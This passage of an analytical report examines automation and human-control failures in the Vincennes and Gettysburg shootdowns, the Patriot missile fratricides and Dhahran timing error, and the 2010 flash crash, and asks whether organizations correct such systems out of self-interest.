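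His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal and censured the air-defence officer for passing it on unchecked. Crowe doubted it was decisive, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was flying straight at the ship without answering. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci withdrew the censure, as the Los Angeles Times reported that August in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

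If Crowe was right, correct altitude reports would not have saved the airliner. The false descent still reveals more about Aegis than any other part of the case, because the crew reported that the plane was descending while the system recorded it climbing.

### Rival explanations for the false descent

Fogarty consulted Navy medical specialists and adopted their explanation, "scenario fulfillment". According to this explanation, the coordinator had become convinced that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit that belief. The crew had some reason to expect a warplane. Of the 150 challenges that US ships in the Gulf had issued over the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners.

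Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, compared the competing accounts and reported an objection. According to Rogers's memoir, the same medical team had called it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate consoles would share one misperception. Rogers had an obvious interest in defending his crew, but the objection is fair if the five reached their conclusions separately. Crowe was not sure they had. Some may have heard the coordinator on the voice circuit and later remembered seeing what he had described. One supervisor certainly misremembered, recalling the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles. The tapes show that it reached that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

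Another explanation is the design of the displays. An operator's console gave the aircraft's current altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so the operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show live altitude. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused range with altitude, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The figures were close enough to confuse. As the range fell from 15 miles to 10, the altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000, and someone who heard the numbers twelve, eleven and ten might have thought the aircraft was losing a thousand feet every mile.

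Crist thought a quick look at the console would have exposed the mistake. One look would have contradicted a claim that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet, but disproving a claim that it was descending required comparing two altitude readings.

Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, proposed a third explanation in a 1992 thesis written with Rogers's cooperation. Ships that share radar data may give the same aircraft two track numbers, and Aegis automatically keeps one. The Vincennes first listed the airliner as 4474, but Aegis changed this to 4131, which Ding describes as the number the Sides had entered. In Dotterway's reconstruction, 4474 passed to a US Navy attack aircraft descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked for 4474 would have seen the attack aircraft's descent instead of the airliner's track.

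Fogarty's chronology gives this idea some support. It confirms the change of number and shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor remembered the airliner doing 445 knots, although Aegis recorded about 380. But the operator's readout put the aircraft 110 miles away, so nobody who read all of it could have thought the aircraft was about to attack. Aegis also dropped the track forty seconds later, and by Fogarty's partly estimated timings Rogers had not yet heard of any descent. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his air-defence officer called up on their own consoles, so nobody can check whether either of them looked at the wrong track.

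The airliner's climb, its civilian code, the missing indicator and the change of number are well established, but the reason for the false reports remains uncertain, partly because nobody recorded the crew's internal conversations. Roberts doubted that anyone would ever know for certain, and she and Dotterway later asked in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995) how much the switched numbers could have contributed. The explanations could both be true, since a man expecting an attack is less likely to check a number that seems to confirm it.

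### Warnings before the accident

The electronics company RCA won the main Aegis contract in 1969. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer there in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar equipment. He wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it. Jaffe concedes that his managers had some good objections. The screen had little room, more information might overload the operators, and the width of the radar's beam made rates of climb hard to calculate. His supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator.

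The Navy had little opportunity to discuss the software requirements. Jaffe recalls that RCA wrote them, sent them to the Navy for review and then got one meeting of a few hours. The Navy's representatives were senior project managers who had not operated such systems in combat. The military software standard of the time relied heavily on waterfall development, which also made it hard for designers and users to revise the requirements together.

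Jaffe gave this account in 2023, nearly fifty years after the dispute and long after the shootdown had made his side look right. Hindsight is less of a problem with the criticism of Aegis testing by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office published it three weeks after the shootdown but had finished its interviews by March 1988. By Ding's account, the auditors objected that RCA's test site was on land, that it could not fire real missiles and that the version tested there differed from the one in service. They also found that crews could guess when a mock attack was coming and from where, because the threats always came from the same area and other aircraft left it beforehand. Ding cites a later *Newsweek* investigation that said the Navy feared Congress would stop paying for Aegis if the trials went badly. If so, the Navy had a reason not to look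 too hard for faults.

A smaller failure in the Gulf was also a warning. On 8 June 1988, the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. The American embassy apologized, and on 28 June the task force sent its ships airline schedules for the first time. Fogarty does not say whether the near miss prompted this. The near miss gave the Navy a chance to prevent a larger failure, but the schedules were too weak a precaution. The Vincennes's crew consulted the schedule on 3 July, but Flight 655 was running late.

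### In what sense the Navy lost control

Aegis did nothing on 3 July that the crew had not ordered, so defenders of the self-interest argument can fairly say that no machine escaped from its owners. But control also includes seeing what is happening and predicting how a system will perform where it is used, and the Navy fell short on both. Its computers held the correct altitude and IFF code, but neither reached the man with the firing key. Fogarty wrote that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean and that its weapons often reacted faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Near a busy airfield, this meant that a captain could destroy an aircraft well before he could identify it.

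The crew's error was also the opposite of automation bias, because they believed one another rather than the machine. The air-defence officer, who knew and trusted his operators, testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers had moved him to the seat beside his own, leaving a less experienced and not yet fully qualified officer in the post that should have provided a second check.

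Saying that Aegis functioned as designed means that it met its specification. Fogarty evidently thought the specification could be improved, because he asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the Navy to look into a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Jaffe had proposed. Yet Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. Military boards of inquiry tend to avoid questions about how a system was bought and designed, so they may understate what the deployer could have known in advance.

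Rogers also had more reason to fear waiting too long, which would endanger his own crew, than firing too soon, which would endanger strangers. He still held fire past the 20-mile limit he had announced, so he gave the strangers' safety some weight. The United States did not agree to pay the victims' families $62 million until 1996, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*. The Vincennes itself was a billion-dollar ship. Crowe strongly supported keeping an Aegis cruiser in the area because he thought it was the best defence against Iran's shore-launched Silkworm missiles. The Navy therefore knowingly accepted some of the danger of operating there, although nobody had intended to shoot down an airliner.

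### The Gettysburg and the Navy jet

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet and narrowly missed another. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The Gettysburg was in the Red Sea defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets had attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen a few hours earlier. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the first jet's two crew members were returning to the carrier when they saw a missile rise from the Gettysburg and turn towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

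The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with names and punishments blacked out. This time the equipment had been failing. The ship's IFF had broken down intermittently for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was out for about three hours that evening. The crew on watch did not know the IFF was down. The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

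The crew also made mistakes that the faulty equipment does not explain. They believed every friendly aircraft had landed, did not follow identification procedures, and ignored or failed to hear calls to cease fire. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators as saying that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft to be friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent".

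Poor preparation made both kinds of failure more dangerous. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for its group of ships, but it had operated with them on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that night's strikes. A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

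The battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, even though a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us." A prompt order could hardly have saved the first jet, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. The delay was still dangerous, because the cruiser had targeted a third Super Hornet and might have fired again.

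U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, although it also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. The passages that The War Zone quotes from the full report suggest that faulty equipment made the misidentification much more likely, but that a crew that knew about the faults, or checked its other information, could still have avoided it.

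### What had changed in 36 years

The Vincennes's computers showed the correct information and the crew passed on something wrong, while the Gettysburg's crew trusted the degraded picture they received. In both cases, though, people expecting an attack misread an aircraft's identity through IFF, and nobody who knew better stopped the captain in time. Fogarty had asked in 1988 for better IFF equipment and for exercises that mixed harmless aircraft with hostile ones. The faults on the Gettysburg were different, but the Navy had known for decades about the danger of confusing friendly or civilian aircraft with attackers.

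The Navy criticized its own people more harshly this time. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the ships' faulty equipment and lack of practice. The Gettysburg's captain left his post in January 2025, although The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour.

Officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships generally, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in the system. That is roughly the price of one jet, since the Navy valued another F/A-18F lost on the same deployment at $60 million. Officials also listed 15 new training initiatives. This response is fairly good evidence for the weak version of the self-interest argument, in which failure leads to correction. The strong version is harder to defend, because the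 Navy had left a ship with failing IFF in charge of air defence while its own pilots were in the air.

The Navy itself suffered the harm from this failure, but that risk had not been enough to prevent it, largely because knowledge of the danger was scattered. Some of the crew knew about the IFF failures, others knew how little the ships had trained together, and Wikoff admitted that he had not connected the two. The case does not establish how often such failures happen. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times.

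It is also unclear how quickly the Navy acted. Accounts by the men who ejected appeared on social media early in 2025. Air Force Times reports that investigators attributed this to the aircrew being upset that nobody seemed to be doing anything to prevent another shootdown.

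## Investigations: the Patriot missile system, 1991 to 2003

On both Aegis cruisers, a person had to decide to fire, but the US Army's Patriot, a mobile air-defence missile system made by Raytheon, can also fire without anyone's approval. In 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet over Kuwait and an American one over Iraq, killing three airmen. Official inquiries examined each failure, but the fullest account of how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automation is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. He first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's review of the 2003 shootdowns.

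### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. Two operators in the control station watch a screen where symbols show how the computer has classified each object in the sky. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, because operators have few chances to influence what the computer does next.

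Hawley once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the automatic mode's logic came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to engage, its computer largely controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system that would have engaged the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where fewer objects could be mistaken for a warhead and commanders would have accepted great risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in much more crowded airspace.

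Some officers wanted to use automatic fire routinely, but studies that Hawley worked on suggested the logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. This modestly supports the strong version of the self-interest argument, since the Army acted before any accident. But the Army left the mode in the software, partly because Safeguard had already supplied it and partly because it might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

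In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that this policy lasted until ballistic missiles "opened the door" to automatic fire. From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, such as the Scuds that Iraq fired during the 1991 Gulf War. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, and even Hawley accepts that intercepting one is too fast and complicated for a person to approve each step. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode, which was no safer than before but could intercept ballistic missiles when semi-automatic mode could not.

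### The failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile struck an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the air base there but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (General Accounting Office, 1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in how its computer kept time.

Patriot tracked a missile by repeatedly predicting its position. After the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate where to look next. It then processed only the radar signals from that patch of sky, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud, and the battery could engage it. If the range gate was in the wrong place, the system had no target to engage.

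The clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on, and the computer converted this count into seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the calculated time was about 0.34 seconds behind. A missile travelling at two kilometres a second, the speed that GAO's distances imply, covers almost 700 metres in that time.

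| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its error was about five times the error at which tracking failed.

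The Army had designed Patriot to move around Europe and to run for only a few hours in each place. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their batteries, but American commanders decided against it because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The first sign of trouble came on 11 February, when the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. The office wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

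The office's staff assumed, however, that other crews did not run their batteries for so long, and they never used the Israeli data to calculate when the system would stop working. The calculation is simple, since a gate that shifts by 20% in 8 hours will shift by 50% in 20 hours. On 21 February, they warned crews that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long that was.

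The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that say the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. According to GAO, it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Both dates may be right, since the Army had to arrange air and road transport during the war. The crew could have managed without the software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

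The Army had strong reason to protect its own soldiers, and a restart would have taken a minute and a half. It also corrected the software quickly, much as one would expect from the weak version of the argument. It lacked knowledge only in a narrow sense, because the people who had the data did not draw the one conclusion the crew needed.

### Confidence after the Gulf War

Despite Dhahran, Patriot came out of the war with a strong reputation. President George H. W. Bush told Raytheon's employees that it had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). A congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that Patriot had shot down at most four of 47. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the Army eventually cut its claim from 45 to 24. Successes were easy to overcount because interceptors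 exploded in the sky even when they missed, and a Scud that landed on empty ground could be mistaken for one that Patriot had stopped.

Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" and kept using the automatic mode despite unconfirmed reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992, while working at Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air-defence school, he reviewed the research on how people supervise automated systems. He concluded in a paper that the Army was heading for trouble, but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army later staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less.

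Hawley recalls that an investigator of the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything" that went wrong, but people remember successful warnings better than mistaken ones. Test records give more independent evidence. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes a 1996 Pentagon report that Patriot had shown "very high 'fratricide' levels" (attacks on one's own side) in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot battery with simulated missiles would have destroyed four F-16 fighters flying together. Boese separately confirmed the 2000 and 2002 incidents with the US Joint Forces Command in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

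IFF, the radio equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft, was another known weakness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing just after the war that crews in earlier exercises had identified too few aircraft. Some transponders, the radios that reply to IFF requests, had jammed because they received too many requests at once. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and said that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

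### Why the faults remained

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers assumed that operators would catch these mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. Meanwhile, the Army taught operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

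Hawley also criticizes his own profession. When the Army's human-factors specialists noticed that crews were struggling, other officials tended to dismiss this as a training problem to be dealt with later, and the specialists let them. Usually nobody dealt with it later, and Patriot's waterfall development made such problems harder to correct.

Money and careers may also have mattered. The Pentagon spent about $3 billion improving Patriot between the two wars, much of it to make it better at hitting ballistic missiles. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News he believed the people running Patriot knew about the misidentified aircraft, but that hitting targets came first in spending and priority. Joseph Cirincione, who led the congressional investigation into Patriot's Gulf War record, said, "You don't get promoted for reporting bad news."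 He was a long-standing critic, and he was describing a general tendency rather than accusing a particular official of hiding a fault.

Hawley describes an organization that misjudged its own system, while Coyle and Cirincione describe one that tolerated a known problem because something else was more rewarding. The test results fit either account. The missile threat was also real, and the worst known Patriot failure until then was a battery that did not fire.

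### The British Tornado

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they deployed up to 40 American Patriot batteries and 22 from four other countries. They expected heavy missile attacks and worried about chemical warheads. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what the RAF's board of inquiry found.

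An American Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) request and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent, and killed both men aboard instantly.

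The computer's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. A reply to the encrypted IFF request would have prevented the misclassification, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

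The battery was also unusually isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners who set them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

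Hawley's 2007 report says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while the board said they had one minute. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, so its figure is probably more accurate, unless the two figures measure different intervals. The difference matters because the board believed a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had trained on generic threats, not on recognizing false alarms, and waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile.

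People launched this interceptor, so by the board's account the crew was formally in control, but it had almost no information except the computer's classification. Hawley argues that automation in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. The board considered this crew fully trained, but its description of the training is close to Hawley's. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF. It concluded that the crew had followed the rules and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

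### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Cirincione told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood Patriot down after the first shootdown until it understood the cause. The Army kept the batteries running, and a day or two later an American F-16 pilot detected a radar locking on to him, took it for an enemy system and fired a missile at it. The missile hit a Patriot battery's radar, but nobody was hurt. Government Executive reports that the battery's crew had left it in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the system had identified the F-16 as hostile.

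Robert Riggs, a television reporter staying with that battery, told CBS News that its screens had been showing ballistic missiles that did not exist. An Army report acknowledged the same problem at various Patriot sites in the region. The computers usually corrected themselves, but Riggs once saw a Raytheon technician burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. One F-16 pilot said "the Patriots scared the Hell out of us," according to an article about the incident on the website Trench Art.

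The Army took one precaution after a Patriot shot down the Tornado. Commanders wanted each target checked again before firing, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, and the computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared during operations near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and prominent critic of Patriot, suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's signals. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode and the computer already had a target, so the first available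 launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

The battery fired two PAC-3 interceptors, a new type that uses its own seeker to steer into a target at the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile for the seekers to find, but Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. He saw the missiles, reported them by radio, and turned away, but they followed him and killed him.

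The precaution had created a new way for this accident to happen. Because the computer was still ready to fire, an order that sounded like a preparation for shooting was in effect the decision to shoot. Switching to semi-automatic mode would have required someone to approve the target, but it would also have made real ballistic missiles harder to stop.

Other accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ from Hawley's. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, according to which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Their reports made one another more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, according to which an operator approved the computer's recommendation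 without checking the other information he had.

Hawley's version is the most detailed and explains how the battery could fire without anyone intending it to. If he is right, the Army literally lost control of the battery. The other accounts describe people choosing to fire but relying on the computer's assessment instead of their own, which is closer to automation bias. Central Command's summary also shows why agreement between operators may be poor evidence. If interference affected both batteries, it could have caused the same error in both reports.

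Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone. Hawley thought a reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### How often Patriot chose the wrong target

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot batteries in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. CBS News counts 12 engagements, three of them with American or British aircraft, which gives 25%. The third aircraft is the F-16, which no Patriot fired at, so Hawley's figure better measures the share of engagements in which Patriot fired on its own side, though 11 is a small number for calculating a rate.

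Patriot looks much safer when measured against the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for roughly every 20,000 sorties. There were about 4,500 friendly flights for each ballistic missile that the batteries engaged, so even very rare mistakes about aircraft could account for a large share of the shots. The Defense Science Board similarly points out that, with about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so a failure with a very low probability could still occur.

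The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, in which no Iraqi aircraft flew and Iraq fired relatively few missiles. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. Taking Patriot out of service after it shot down the Tornado would have spared White, but it would also have left coalition troops exposed to some of those missiles. The Army was not obviously wrong to think that it gained more by continuing to use Patriot, even if it could have done so more safely.

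### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriot units, responded most firmly. After White's death, it forbade the units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission. Patriot did not fire again during the war, and luckily Iraq sent no more missiles for it to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

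It may have helped that the Air Force had its own pilots in the sky. The Army operated Patriot, but the men Patriot killed served in the Royal Air Force and the US Navy. An enemy missile that got through would have hit the Army's own batteries and the troops around them. The Army's operators therefore had more to fear from holding fire than from firing at the wrong target, even though they and the pilots belonged to the same coalition.

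The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, connecting the air-defence systems to give crews a fuller picture, and giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. The Army made some changes along these lines. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It gives commanders the control they had sought from standby, without the risk of triggering an unexpected launch. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

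Other problems were harder to fix. The Army's board of inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training and criticized the emphasis on rote drills. But when the Army tested a major software upgrade in 2006, Hawley's team saw fratricides and the conditions that lead to them far too often. The request to release the upgrade mostly omitted these problems, although an Army evaluation found that the new version required more of operators than the training standard provided. A few years later, the Pentagon's director of testing reached the same conclusion about a newer version.

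By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system is not always right, which he considered perhaps the most important change. But he reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. He did not think Patriot units qualified as high-reliability organizations. He also doubted that better training would be enough, because people are bad at watching for rare failures and intervening within seconds. The military already required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in Hawley's experience it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console.

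The Patriot case is mixed evidence for the weak version of the argument. The Army corrected the system, but its first correction contributed to a second shootdown. It also repaired the software more readily than it changed how it trained and assigned people.

The Army's later rules also leave a gap when the computer misclassifies a target. Brookings reports that, 17 years after the Tornado shootdown, the Army's manual required crews to use manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles, to reduce the risk of fratricide. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode and typically used automatic. In 2003, the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery that killed White fired at what it had classified as a ballistic missile, so the manual-only rule for aircraft would not have applied to either shot.

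## Investigations: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Patriot's operators had seconds to overrule the computer. People who supervise trading programs often have less time, because the programs can send thousands of orders a second. But a trading firm that loses control usually loses its own money, which should make it careful. Two American cases test whether it does. On 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes, with no news to explain the fall. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in one morning.

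### How programs trade

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and offers to sell at slightly higher prices. Someone who wants to trade at once accepts the best offer on the other side. If that offer is too small, the rest of the order goes to the next best one, and so on. A large order can therefore move the price far when the book holds few offers.

Market makers supply many of these offers. They stand ready to buy and to sell, and earn the small gap between the two prices. They avoid holding much for long, because a fall in the price could cost them far more than they earn from the gap. By 2010, computers did much of this work. The most active firms, known as high-frequency traders, bought and sold all day and held almost nothing at the end of it.

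An investor with a lot to sell would get a poor price by offering everything at once. To avoid this, the investor can use an execution algorithm, a program that divides the order into small pieces and sends them to the exchange over minutes or hours. The program may set its pace by the clock, the price or the volume of other people's trading. Pacing by volume assumes that a busy market can absorb more.

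### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report. The report's account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000.

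Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, buy orders in the E-mini order book had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual-fund company, which the press soon identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts to hedge the shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

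The program would sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so it would sell 900 contracts if 10,000 had changed hands and 3,600 if 40,000 had. This makes sense if heavy trading means that many investors want to buy, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were largely selling to one another. In one period of about 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume that the program followed without adding any lasting demand.

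The program's own sales could also raise the volume. If it sold a contract to someone who kept it, the volume would rise by one contract, and the program's sales in the next minute would rise by only 0.09 of a contract. But if traders passed the contract around until it had changed hands 12 times, the next minute's sales would rise by 1.08 contracts, more than the one it sold, and the program could keep accelerating with no new investor involved. Even much less reselling would make it sell faster just as real buyers were leaving.

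Waddell & Reed had sold on this scale before, combining manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas this entire sale took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts, but from 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes and another 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the market paused. By then, the remaining buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The fall spread to the stock market because some traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares.

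At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard acts when a chain of orders would otherwise push the price outside a preset range. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held a short auction to find a new starting price. Buyers came back, and the E-mini began to recover.

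The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold about 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising quickly. The damage it did therefore depended heavily on who else was willing to trade.

Many individual shares were still falling. The sudden drop triggered pauses that market makers had built into their own systems. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much risk they were carrying and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. A significant number of market makers left the market altogether. With nobody else buying, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers post only because a rule requires them to always quote something. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute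 later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016).

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. They did not cancel trades with smaller price changes, such as a sale at half the earlier price.

### Disagreement about the cause

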